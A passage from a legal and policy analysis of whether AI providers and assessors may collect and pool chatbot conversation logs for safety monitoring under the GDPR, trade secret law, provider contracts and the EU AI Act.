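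The best argument against this reuse begins with the fact that she told a debt-advice firm about her medication and her marriage. The provider would use that disclosure mainly to improve its model for other people, and it would have to search thousands of ordinary conversations to find each real case. "Safety" can also cover almost any improvement to a model. OpenAI, for example, puts improving its models' general capabilities and their safety under the same purpose. The EDPS asks EU institutions to define a specific purpose for each stage of an AI system's life, including training, fine-tuning and use. Purpose limitation would prevent very little if a company could meet that standard by writing "safety".

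This objection is convincing against a provider that keeps a general store of conversations for whatever safety question comes up. It is much weaker if the provider decides in advance which harm it will count, over which months and with which classifier, and rules out action against individuals. That narrower use is probably compatible with the purpose for which the data were collected, especially if each firm does its own counting.

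### Consent, contract, public task and vital interests

A controller that reuses data for a compatible purpose still needs a suitable legal basis. The EDPB says that the controller must check whether the original basis also suits the new use, although Recital 50 of the GDPR seems to remove this requirement by saying that compatible processing needs no separate legal basis. The original basis will often suit the new use if it was legitimate interests or a public task, but often won't if it was consent or a legal obligation. A provider that previously handled the data on the firm's behalf needs its own basis when it becomes a controller.

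Consent would give clients the most control. It must be free, specific and informed, and people can withdraw it at any time. The EDPS warns that valid consent is hard to obtain for generative AI when organisations collect data on a large scale or from someone other than the person concerned. The EDPB advises against relying on consent if there is any doubt that people can refuse freely, and mentions that this may be a problem for unemployed people. It could also be a problem for people seeking help with debts.

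Consent is still possible for some research. The draft describes a chain of fitness studios that asks members whether it may share their coded data for research in sports medicine. Members can join without consenting, can withdraw consent later, and must renew it every three years. A debt-advice firm could ask a similar question about research into the safety of AI advice.

A pool limited to clients who consent would be smaller but still useful. If a fifth of clients at all 400 deployers agreed, and were as likely as the rest to be affected, the expected number of cases would fall from 400 a month to 80. If cases then doubled, the rise would still be about nine standard deviations. Distressed clients might be less likely to agree, which would make the measured rate too low, but a stable bias matters less when comparing the months before and after an update. Consent is useless for catching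 abuse, because abusers such as extortion gangs would refuse.

Contract works as a legal basis for processing the client's data to answer her question. It is harder to rely on for pooling, because the firm can advise her without adding her conversation to a study. The provider may have no contract with her, since its customer is the firm.

The public-task basis requires a task laid down in EU or member state law. It can cover private organisations as well as public ones, and a university with a legal mandate for research may be able to use it. A provider can't create such a task by declaring that its work benefits the public. The EDPB says that a task set by a non-EU country does not count, so an AI safety institute in Washington or London couldn't rely on its own government's mandate.

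The vital interests basis covers situations such as a threat to someone's life. OpenAI cites it for alerts about teenagers' safety, which can go to a parent when its systems detect a serious risk. The EDPB expects research to rely on vital interests only rarely, when no other basis clearly fits. This basis suits a warning about one teenager in danger much better than a count of thousands of conversations to see whether an update has made a model worse. Most providers that have no legal obligation to do the monitoring are therefore left with legitimate interests as their legal basis.

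### The legitimate-interests test

Legitimate interests allow processing without consent if it passes three steps, which the EDPB applies to AI models in Opinion 28/2024.

A legitimate interest must be lawful, precisely worded and real rather than speculative. The opinion says that improving threat detection in an information system may qualify. "Making AI safer" is probably too vague, but measuring how often a model discourages distressed people from seeking help should qualify, particularly since Sharma and colleagues found related harms in real conversations.

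**Necessity** requires that the processing help achieve the purpose and that there be no less intrusive way to do so. Under the opinion, regulators should pay particular attention to the amount of personal data. A provider interested only in detecting a doubling would therefore struggle to justify collecting records from all 400 deployers, since a month's records from nine would be enough. Detecting a 10% rise with the same confidence would take 900 deployer-months, or just over two months of records from the whole group.

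The opinion is less clear about how well the alternative has to work. Its main text refers to alternatives that would achieve the purpose "just as effectively". A footnote quotes a lower standard from Advocate General Poiares Maduro's advice to the EU's Court of Justice in *Huber* (2008), a case about Germany's central register of foreign residents. He argued that an alternative need only perform adequately, so local registers would be preferable to a central one even if the central one were more effective or convenient.

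Under Maduro's standard, a provider could not store conversations centrally if local counts revealed the increase. Under the stricter wording, the provider could answer that counts don't show what the update broke. That argument would justify reading some conversations, but far from all of them. In a month with 800 real cases and 2,000 false alarms, the classifier would flag 2,800 of the 20 million conversations, and reviewers could start with a sample of those.

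The controller's interest must not be outweighed by the interests and rights of the people concerned. The client has strong reasons to object. The EDPB describes financial data as highly private and says using it may have serious effects. It also considers whether the people concerned are vulnerable, whether the company has a direct relationship with them and whether it combines datasets.

According to the opinion, an AI model can endanger the mental health of vulnerable people by recommending inappropriate content, and benefits to the people concerned can also count in favour of the processing. Finding out whether the chatbot steers people away from help could therefore protect clients as well as intrude on them. Under the EDPB's 2026 draft, genuine research often carries significant weight.

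Much depends on what clients can reasonably expect. The opinion says that a line in a privacy policy is not enough to create such an expectation. The 2026 draft suggests consulting organisations that represent the people concerned, so a provider could ask debt charities what their clients would accept. The opinion also cites a 2023 case about Meta, in which the EU's Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh users' rights when the processing was so extensive and unexpected, particularly where the user was a child.

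A controller can strengthen its case for relying on legitimate interests by adding safeguards, but the EDPB counts only those that go beyond what the GDPR requires. Letting people opt out without giving a reason might count, and so might publishing the balancing test. Deleting data that the company no longer needs would not, because the law already requires it. Clients have a right to object to processing based on legitimate interests, though a controller can sometimes refuse if it has compelling grounds or the research serves a public interest.

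Abuse monitoring with short retention and harm counts compiled by each firm have a good chance of passing this test. A permanent central archive of every deployer's conversations probably doesn't, because its purpose would be hard to state precisely and less intrusive methods can answer many of the same questions.

### Health details and people who never used the chatbot

Article 9 prohibits the processing of special category data unless one of ten exceptions applies. Legitimate interests are not among them, so a provider that passes all three steps above still needs one of these exceptions to use the client's remark about her antidepressants.

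The EDPB reads the category broadly, to include sensitive information that someone could infer from the data, so a classifier's label of "distressed" may itself be health data. Searching for harm would then create a new sensitive record about the client, even if she had never mentioned her medication.

In the 2023 Meta case, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9's prohibition unless an exception applies. The EDPB repeats this ruling in Opinion 28/2024 but does not analyse Article 9 further. A month of 50,000 conversations from a debt-advice service will almost certainly contain health details. The provider could try to filter them out before pooling, but it would lose many of the conversations it needs, in which distressed people ask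 for help.

Explicit consent could cover what the client says about herself. The exception for information people have clearly made public doesn't cover a private chat, and the one for vital interests applies only when someone is physically or legally unable to consent. The other realistic exceptions, such as those for research, statistics or a substantial public interest, need a basis in EU or national law.

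Countries have different laws on using personal data for research and statistics. Section 27(1) of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows both without consent if the work is necessary and the controller's interests substantially outweigh those of the person concerned. The EDPB also lists research exceptions in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, among others, but says it has not reviewed them. A pool that covers several countries may therefore have to satisfy several national laws. Safety monitoring that counts as neither research nor statistics would need another law that covers it.

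The client's husband is a harder case. Information about his gambling may also be health data if it points to an addiction, but he can't consent to a study he has never heard of. He never used the chatbot and probably doesn't know that it has information about him, and his wife's consent covers only her own data. The firm could ask clients to leave other people out, but debts often involve partners and families, and ignoring them would make the advice worse. Only an exception based in law is likely to allow the study to use data about people like him.

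The GDPR also normally allows private companies to use data about criminal convictions and offences only under official control or where the law authorises it. This rule may cover abuse-monitoring labels such as "suspected fraud" when they are attached to an identifiable account.

### How two organisations state their grounds

OpenAI's European policy, last updated on 24 August 2026, uses different legal bases for different purposes:

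| Purpose | Legal basis OpenAI gives |
|---|---|
| Answering prompts | Contract |
| Preventing fraud, crime and misuse | Legal obligation where one exists, otherwise legitimate interests |
| Research and improving models, including their safety | Legitimate interests, including those of "broader society" |
| Safety alerts about teenagers | Vital interests |

The policy also treats blocking abuse and improving safety differently in practice. Users can opt out of having their conversations used for model training, which OpenAI says also helps improve safety. The policy doesn't mention a similar opt-out for abuse monitoring, though users can object to any processing based on legitimate interests. This largely follows the distinction in the compatibility test, since an opt-out would make abuse monitoring useless but would only leave a safety study with less data.

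OpenAI's table of legal bases lists no separate Article 9 ground for health details that users type. OpenAI may have a justification it doesn't publish there, but a user who mentions antidepressants can't tell from the table which exception covers a later safety study.

Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset*, describes logs collected from an AI tool for security work. The tool sends logs to its developer unless the user opts out. As the legal basis, Mayoral-Vilches cites legitimate interests in maintaining and improving security tools, together with the Article 89 safeguards for scientific research. He also says the developer removes the fields that attribute a session to someone before delivering any data.

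Article 89 is not a legal basis, so the developer has to rely on legitimate interests alone to justify this collection. The research rules can help only if the work is scientific research, and improving a security tool doesn't automatically qualify. Leaving the default setting on is not consent. The opt-out does count in the developer's favour when balancing interests, but other people whose details appear in a log can't use it.

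## Customer contracts and trade secrecy, 2016 to early 2026

A company could comply fully with the GDPR and still have no right to pool its prompts. The GDPR protects information about people, but many of the most sensitive business prompts, such as source code or privileged legal advice, are not about people. The debt-advice firm might type that a certain bank will settle overdue loans for 40% of the balance if the firm keeps the offer confidential. Deleting every client's name from that prompt would not protect the bank, because the prompt would still reveal the offer.

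Trade secret law and confidentiality contracts protect this kind of information. They apply alongside the GDPR, so anyone who wants to reuse a prompt that mixes a client's debts with a bank's offer has to comply with all three.

### The legal test for a trade secret

The EU and the US both adopted their current trade secret rules in 2016. *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires that a trade secret has commercial value, that reasonable steps are taken to keep it secret, and that people who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it and can't readily get it.

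The US Defend Trade Secrets Act has a similar test, now in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021). The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

Both laws can protect a collection whose parts are not secret individually. The directive covers the "precise configuration and assembly" of components, and the American definition includes compilations. For example, a month of a company's questions to a chatbot could show that it plans to open a factory in Poland, even if each question, such as one about Polish payroll tax, reveals little. A reviewer who cleared prompts for pooling one at a time would miss that secret.

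### Whether a provider's copy weakens the claim

Companies routinely share trade secrets with suppliers without losing legal protection, as long as the supplier has a duty to keep them confidential. Two American rulings from early 2026 illustrate the risk users take when they give an AI company information without such a duty in place.

Rebecca Trinidad, who represented herself, sued OpenAI for taking what she called her "protocols and frameworks" for AI systems, which she had developed using ChatGPT. OpenAI won in January, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics*. The judge found that she had not alleged any reasonable measures to keep the material secret, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint*. The judge also found that by typing it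 into ChatGPT, she had disclosed it to a company with no obligation to protect it, and so her "property right is extinguished". Trinidad replied that OpenAI's terms gave her ownership of the outputs and that she had no real choice about accepting those terms. The judge held both points irrelevant to whether she had kept the information secret, which was the question in the case.

The other ruling concerned legal privilege, which lets a party withhold certain communications with lawyers, and material prepared for litigation, from an opponent. Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to draft reports on his possible defence. Rakoff (2026), in *Memorandum*, held that prosecutors could read them. The claim of attorney-client privilege failed simply because Claude is not a lawyer, but the judge also found that the chats were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy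 allowed it to collect prompts and outputs, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators.

Other courts have been more protective. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) describes a Texas judge's June 2026 ruling that a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations can qualify as protected preparation for a lawsuit. The judge agreed with two federal courts that using the tool had not waived the protection, and disagreed with a third.

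Trinidad had a consumer account, and O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) notes that Heppner used the consumer version of Claude, so neither had business terms. According to Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026), the outcome in such cases depends on how the AI platform received the information and what it was allowed to do with it. A business whose provider promises secrecy, doesn't train on the text and deletes it within 30 days should therefore have a much stronger claim than Trinidad did.

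Temporary storage alone probably does little damage to a trade secret, but the risk rises if the provider may do more with the text. If a contract let the provider pass prompts to a research pool whose members had no duty of secrecy, the customer's position would be much closer to Trinidad's. Even a clause allowing disclosure to a government safety institute could help an opponent, since Rakoff counted possible disclosure to regulators against Heppner. A cautious lawyer might refuse such a clause even without expecting to lose in court, because the customer would bear the risk while most of the benefits of pooling would go to others.

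### Disclosures that the law protects

The European Union's trade secrets directive treats acquiring, using or disclosing a trade secret as lawful to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it. It also leaves in place any law that requires companies to disclose secrets to the public or the authorities in the public interest. Lawmakers could therefore permit the pooling of usage data for safety assessment without amending the directive, although any recipient, including a public authority, may still have to keep the information confidential.

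The GDPR's legal bases probably don't count as this kind of permission, because they cover a company's duties to the people in the data, not to the bank that made the 40% offer. The directive also doesn't change contract law, so lawmakers writing a safety exception would have to decide whether it overrides confidentiality clauses.

Without such a law, someone who discloses a secret must rely on narrower defences. Under the directive, a court must dismiss a trade secret claim if the person was exercising freedom of expression, or revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the public. These defences suit someone who already knows about a problem. For example, an employee of the provider might see that the model now discourages twice as many distressed people from seeking help, learn that managers have decided to ignore it, and tell a regulator. An assessor who wants logs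 from 400 deployers to find out whether anything is wrong has no misconduct to reveal yet.

Another defence covers the protection of "a legitimate interest recognised by Union or national law". It might apply more broadly, since the directive's introduction warns against undermining public safety and public health. But a company relying on it would have to pool the data first and find out in court whether the defence applied.

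American law is narrower still. Under the U.S. Code, an individual is immune from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity may not cover disclosing evidence that a model gives bad advice slightly more often, because that may not violate any law.

### Contract terms since 2023

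In practice, contracts determine which business prompts are kept long enough to be pooled. Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on customers' API data unless they opt in. By default, it still keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or others from harm.

OpenAI says these logs are for enforcing its policies and agreements and mitigating harmful uses of AI. That purpose clearly covers investigating an extortion gang's use of the model, but less clearly covers counting how often the model gives harmful advice to an innocent client. The directive makes it unlawful to use a trade secret in breach of a contractual limit on its use, so a provider that lawfully holds the logs could still use them unlawfully. A contract can restrict reuse much as purpose limitation does under the GDPR,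 even for prompts that contain no personal data.

Because of the 30-day limit, a provider that wants to compare the months before and after an update has to run the classifier during those months and keep the counts.

OpenAI customers who want less storage can apply for one of two controls. Modified abuse monitoring keeps prompts and responses out of the abuse logs. Zero data retention does the same and also stops OpenAI's main text services from saving responses for later use.

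| What OpenAI keeps | Default | Modified abuse monitoring | Zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses in abuse logs | Up to 30 days | No, with rare exceptions for images and files | No, with the same exceptions |
| Content that a feature stores in order to work | Yes, for some features | Yes, for some features | Only for features that the control doesn't cover |
| Images that may show child sexual abuse | Yes, for human review | Yes, for human review | Yes, for human review |
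| Account data and usage statistics | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI can still keep some data under "zero data retention." The control does not cover features such as stored conversations and uploaded files, which can keep content until the customer deletes it. OpenAI may also hold encrypted intermediate results on its processors for up to 24 hours to avoid processing a repeated prompt from scratch.

The last row of the table matters most for safety assessment. Usage statistics could supply the total number of conversations, which an assessor needs to calculate a rate, but the number of harmful conversations is harder to get. OpenAI describes classifier outputs as metadata derived from customer content, and its controls exclude the content itself. Read literally, this could allow OpenAI to keep a classifier's score after discarding the text, but a customer who negotiated zero retention might object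 to that reading.

Customers need OpenAI's approval to use these controls. Those who use them become responsible for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's policies, so they take on part of the work of detecting abuse. A law firm with zero data retention can monitor its own staff, but it can't see that a criminal group is trying the same scheme on 30 other firms.

Other companies have different defaults. If Anthropic's newer help page is right, customers of all but the strongest Claude models get by default most of what OpenAI's customers must apply for. For most OpenAI models, Microsoft and AWS keep only text that shows signs of abuse. An assessor who obtained all the stored text from these companies would have nearly everything from some customers, only suspicious text from others and nothing from the rest.

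Customers with the most sensitive prompts have the most reason to ask for zero retention, so the missing customers would not be a random sample. Location would also affect who is missing, because OpenAI will store data in Europe only for customers who have one of these controls or a newer arrangement that keeps some content.

If 100 of the 400 deployers had zero retention, a doubling of harm across the other 300 would still be a rise of about 17 standard deviations. But if the update affected only the 20 deployers that serve people in financial trouble, and 15 of those had zero retention, the remaining five would go from five cases to ten. That is a rise of just over two standard deviations, which an assessor could easily mistake for chance.

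### Consent along the supply chain

Suppose a manufacturer wants to buy a smaller rival and has signed an agreement to keep the rival's figures confidential. An employee uploads those figures to a contract-review tool. The tool's vendor sends the text to a model through a cloud reseller, which keeps a copy for abuse monitoring.

In this chain, the manufacturer owes secrecy to the rival, the software vendor to the manufacturer, and the reseller to the vendor. If the model's provider asks the vendor for permission to pool the text, the vendor can waive its own rights but not the manufacturer's, and the manufacturer can't release the rival's figures.

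Passing the text on doesn't remove these duties. Under the directive, a recipient acts unlawfully if it knew, or should have known, that the secret came from someone who was disclosing it unlawfully. American law is similar for anyone who had reason to know the information came through a person with a duty to keep it secret. A provider that collected business prompts in bulk would struggle to argue that it never suspected they contained other people's secrets.

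If the tool lets the model query an outside database or service, that service also receives part of the text. OpenAI tells customers that such third parties apply their own retention policies, so they may keep the text even when OpenAI does not.

Standard contracts could solve much of this for future data. A provider could add to its terms a clause permitting safety counts, and require resellers and vendors to do the same. But every party would have to accept the clause. If each of four parties agreed 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would agree in only 41% of chains. That would leave about 164 of the 400 deployers, which is still plenty to detect a doubling across the whole group, but probably few of them would have secrets like the manufacturer's.

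### Three owners of secrets

The deployer, the provider and the end user can each have secrets in the same log. The deployer's secrets include whatever its employees type and the hidden instructions it wrote to shape its chatbot, which a competitor could copy.

A provider has reasons to protect its classifiers, its model's failure rates and its customers' usage volumes. Abusers who knew what score triggers a review could stay below it, and competitors could cite the failure rates in their sales pitches. A deployer may therefore agree to share its conversations with an outside assessor while the provider withholds the classifier scores needed to interpret them.

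The end user's secrets are the easiest to overlook. A self-employed client might tell the debt-advice chatbot about an invention she has not yet patented, to explain why she expects money next year. The directive gives rights to whoever lawfully controls a secret, which could be her. After the Trinidad ruling, an American court would probably ask whether the firm had promised to keep her messages confidential.

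### Why self-driving companies withhold crash data

Makers of self-driving cars face a similar conflict between safety and secrecy. Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, interviewed 12 people from 12 organisations to find out why companies rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes. Half worked in the conventional car industry and half in specialised self-driving technology, and three had academic affiliations. The researchers held video interviews of 50 to 90 minutes in 2023 and coded the transcripts to identify themes.

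All the participants saw benefits in sharing. One complained that many companies were driving around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data. Privacy was not the main obstacle. Most already blurred faces, and the researchers concluded that privacy may sometimes be an excuse for not sharing.

The participants were more worried about what an expert could work out from the records. Crash data can reveal which events a company considers dangerous, how it builds its machine-learning systems, where its cars fail and who might be liable. Finding the few dangerous moments among routine driving is also expensive. One participant's company had 600 to 700 people labelling data, and participants saw the results of such work as a competitive advantage.

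The study had only 12 participants, recruited through the researchers' personal networks, so it can identify reasons but not show how common they are. It reflects a Western viewpoint and relies on participants' own accounts of their work. Most participants were engineers or researchers, who may not know why their lawyers and executives refuse to share.

The finding about expert inference probably also applies to AI providers. A log with classifier labels shows what a provider counts as harm, how well its classifier works and where its model fails. A harmed client could also use the log as evidence in a lawsuit, so the provider has a reason not to share it, or even not to measure the harm.

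The finding about privacy applies much less well to AI chat logs. Blurring faces removes little useful information from a recording of a near-crash, whereas a chat about despair over debt loses much of its meaning without the personal details. Car companies also mostly work with data from their own vehicles, so they could share the records if they chose to, but an AI provider's logs contain its customers' secrets, which it may have no right to share.

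Some participants favoured what they called "untrusted collaborations", in which companies learn from each other's data without sharing it. One described sending a shared model to each company for training on its own records. Sandhaus and colleagues also report that several participants were more willing to share data with academic partners, who offer a better reputation with less exposure to competitors. The equivalent for chatbots would be for each deployer to run the same classifier on its own logs and send only the counts to a university.

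### What a count gives away

Aggregate counts avoid most of these problems. A report that the debt-advice firm had 2 harmful conversations last month reveals nothing about the bank's offer, the firm's instructions or its client's invention. The directive's definition of a trade secret excludes trivial information, and a count of 2 may well be trivial.

The total number of conversations is more sensitive. A fall from 70,000 one month to 50,000 the next would interest the firm's competitors and potential buyers. An assessor can protect the firm by publishing only totals for the whole group. This doesn't protect the provider, because the totals for 400 deployers of one model give an estimate of that model's failure rate. A provider that wants to keep that rate secret has the same reason to refuse to share counts as to refuse to share the conversations.

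Publishing only totals also fails to protect a deployer that dominates its category. Suppose instead that only three debt-advice firms use the model, with 800,000, 150,000 and 50,000 conversations a month. An assessor publishes the total of 1,000,000 conversations, 40 of them harmful. The middle firm subtracts its own 150,000 conversations and 6 harmful ones, which leaves 850,000 and 34 as its estimate for the largest firm. The largest firm actually had 800,000 and 32, so the estimate is only about 6% too high for traffic and gives the correct failure rate of 4 per 100,000.

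Publishing only the rate would hide the traffic but still reveal roughly how often the largest firm's chatbot fails. Merging debt advice with banking and insurance would hide the firm better but could hide a fault that affects only debt advice. The assessor could instead receive the detailed figures in confidence and publish only figures for the broad categories. Outsiders would then have to trust the assessor about any fault the published figures are too coarse to show.

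## The EU AI Act: duties to monitor and what they allow providers to collect

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, requires some companies to watch for harm after release, but it does not give model providers or outside assessors a right to usage data. Whether those companies may collect conversations to watch for harm depends mostly on the GDPR. Most of the monitoring duties also cover only a short list of sensitive uses, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for those uses until December 2027 at the earliest.

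### Models, systems and their providers

The Act is based on product safety law, as *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* explains. It therefore regulates AI technology itself, whereas the GDPR regulates what organisations do with personal data. The Act has separate rules for AI models and for AI systems, the finished products that contain them. The heaviest duties for systems apply to "high-risk" ones. These include AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I), and AI for sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring (Annex III).

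The Act's heaviest duties for models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold is now under review, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

The Act uses "provider" both for the company that develops a model and for whoever puts a finished system into service under its own name. The debt-advice firm is therefore the provider of its chatbot as well as its deployer, even though another company developed the model. *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* gives the example of a fictional company, RandomCorp, that builds a high-risk system on ModelCorp's model. RandomCorp has to make the system comply with the high-risk rules, and ModelCorp in principle does not. If the debt-advice firm fine-tuned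 the model by training it further on its own examples, it would become a provider of the model only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The chatbot is probably not a high-risk system, because Annex III covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness but not AI that advises them on their debts. It would become high-risk if the firm began using it to score clients for lenders.

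### Duties that create a need for usage data

**Article 55** requires providers of models with systemic risk to test their models and to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those from the models' use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). Providers must also track serious incidents and report relevant information about them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

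The Act's definition of systemic risk partly covers aggregate harm. It includes serious effects on public health or society that can spread "at scale across the value chain", as the effects of a faulty update to 400 products would. But the risk must also be specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", and a provider could argue that the risk of a chatbot talking someone out of ringing a helpline is not, because even a weak chatbot can do that.

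A serious incident is much narrower. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines it as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to an outcome such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A client's suicide after a conversation with the chatbot could qualify, but a doubling in the rate of bad advice would not unless someone connected it to one of those outcomes.

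The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, offers providers one way to show that they comply with Article 55. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter agree to gather information after release about a model's capabilities and effects. If they run their own products on the model, they must monitor it there too. The chapter's examples of suitable methods include user feedback, incident forms, monitoring of public forums, and privacy-preserving logging of inputs and outputs. A signatory can choose logging, but the Code doesn't oblige it to keep everyone's conversations.

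Under the chapter, every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider other risks, including those to public health, but slightly worse debt advice would be included only if a provider decided that it should be.

**Article 72** requires providers of high-risk systems to run post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use to find faults that need correcting. Providers must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 72*. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

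This is the closest the Act comes to a duty to collect usage data, but the article doesn't itself oblige deployers to hand over anything. It covers data that "may be provided by deployers" or that come from other sources. The monitoring also has to show only whether one system still meets the Act's requirements, which doesn't require comparing it with 399 unrelated products.

**Article 73** requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or ten days in the case of a death. The provider must then investigate the incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause until it has informed the authorities (*Chapter IX*, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman).

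**Article 26(5)** requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to monitor their operation and, where relevant, inform the provider. If they have reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. They must report a serious incident immediately. Article 26(6) requires them to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. These logs record events in the system's operation and may not contain whole conversations.

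All of these reports go to the provider of the system, which is often not the provider of the model. Between these two companies, the Act mostly requires the model's provider to inform the system's provider. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access it will give. No similar rule requires the system's provider to send usage data to the model's provider.

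A new ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of people without their consent, also gives some providers a reason to monitor. If a system could foreseeably produce such material, its provider must have reasonable safeguards against this and must correct misuse that it observes or others report. The recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law, mention abuse detection as one possible safeguard and say that following up cases of misuse must fully comply with privacy law. The ban might justify scanning requests to an image generator, but it does not apply to a text conversation about debt.

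### What applies in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules shortly before they were due to take effect. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), this was partly because technical standards were delayed.

| Provision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Article 55: systemic risks and serious incidents | In force since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 |
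| Bans on sexual images without consent and child abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 72 and 73: monitoring and incident reports for high-risk systems | Formally in force since 2 August 2026, with little or no practical effect yet |
| Article 26: duties of organisations using high-risk systems | Not until 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III, or 2 August 2028 for products in Annex I |

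The Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and what those systems must do, but it did not postpone Articles 72 and 73. Until the postponed rules apply, a provider has no requirements against which to monitor its system, so the sensible reading is that the monitoring duty starts when they do.

Even then, a system already on the market will be covered only after its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Companies could dispute whether switching to a new version of the underlying model counts as a significant change.

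The EU also dropped its plan for a binding monitoring template. The original Act required the Commission to set out by February 2026 what every monitoring plan must contain. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template, which the recitals describe as voluntary. A common template might have led companies to record harm in the same way, which would have made their figures easier to combine.

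Article 55 is the only provision now fully in effect that imposes a general duty to assess harm from a model's use, and it applies only to providers of the largest models.

### Whether a duty to assess risk is a legal basis

Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR allows processing that is necessary for a controller to comply with a legal obligation. Under Article 6(3), the obligation must come from EU or national law, and that law must determine the purpose of the processing, serve a public interest and be proportionate. It may also specify which data the controller can use, who can receive them and how long to keep them.

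Providers have good reason to prefer this basis to legitimate interests, because they would not have to balance their interests against the client's. The client would also lose her right to object, and she could not have the data erased while the law required the provider to keep it.

The argument for using Article 55 in this way is that providers must assess risks from the use of a model, which is hard to do without information about how people use it. Under Recital 45 of the GDPR, one law can cover several processing operations, so lawmakers did not have to mention chat logs specifically. The duty is binding, and a provider that neglects it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

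This argument is consistent with Article 2(7) of the AI Act, which leaves the GDPR unaffected, because Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR itself lets controllers process personal data to carry out duties found in other laws.

Recital 63 of the AI Act is a bigger problem because it says the Act should not be understood as providing a legal ground for processing personal data unless it specifically provides otherwise. A provider could reply that its legal ground is in the GDPR and the AI Act supplies only the obligation, that recitals are not binding, and that this one mainly concerns high-risk systems. But the sentence refers to the whole Act, and the provider's reading would leave it with very little effect.

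The other main objection is that Article 55 is too vague, because it doesn't specify which personal data a provider should collect or how long to keep them. A provider might comply through testing, user feedback, monitoring its own app and asking business customers for counts. In 2014, the EDPB's predecessor advised that a legal obligation must be clear about the processing it requires and must not leave the controller undue discretion over how to comply. That advice concerned the law before the GDPR, which had the same legal basis. A client of the debt-advice firm could not tell from Article 55 that the model's developer might store her messages.

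A controller can rely only on an obligation that applies to it. Article 55 applies to the model's provider and not to the firm, which is the controller of the conversations. The firm therefore can't rely on that article to justify handing over its logs.

The objections are stronger for bulk collection, so Article 55 probably does not authorise a provider to store every conversation in case some reveal a risk. It probably does cover records of serious incidents, because it requires providers to document and report relevant information about incidents they learn of, and they can hardly do that without processing details of what happened. The duty to keep high-risk logs for six months will be clearer still, since it specifies who must keep which records and for how long. But it does not address sharing those records for pooling.

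OpenAI's policy is mild evidence for this reading. A year after Article 55 took effect, the company still gave legitimate interests as its basis for research into the safety of its models. Article 55 can help with that basis, because a provider with a statutory duty to assess risks can easily defend its interest in measuring them. The other two steps of the legitimate-interests test would still apply.

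### The express permission for correcting bias

Article 10(5) of the original Act specifically allowed one kind of safety work by letting providers of high-risk systems use special category data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, the Omnibus replaced it with a broader version in a new Article 4a, which also covers the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

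The permission has strict conditions. The company must be unable to correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, restrict access to authorised people, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must also record why it needed the data. The recitals describe correcting bias as a substantial public interest, which connects the permission to one of the GDPR's exceptions for special category data.

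Another condition bars other parties from receiving or otherwise accessing the data, which rules out most pooling. Orrick's description of it as "limits on onward sharing" understates the restriction. The debt-advice firm could use its own logs to check whether the chatbot discourages clients with depression more often than other clients, but it could not send those clients' health details to the model's provider for comparison with data from the other 399 deployers. Each firm could still calculate its own rate and share only the result.

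The permission also doesn't cover most of the harm in the hypothetical. If an update makes the advice worse for everyone equally, the problem is not bias, so a company can't rely on Article 4a to look for it.

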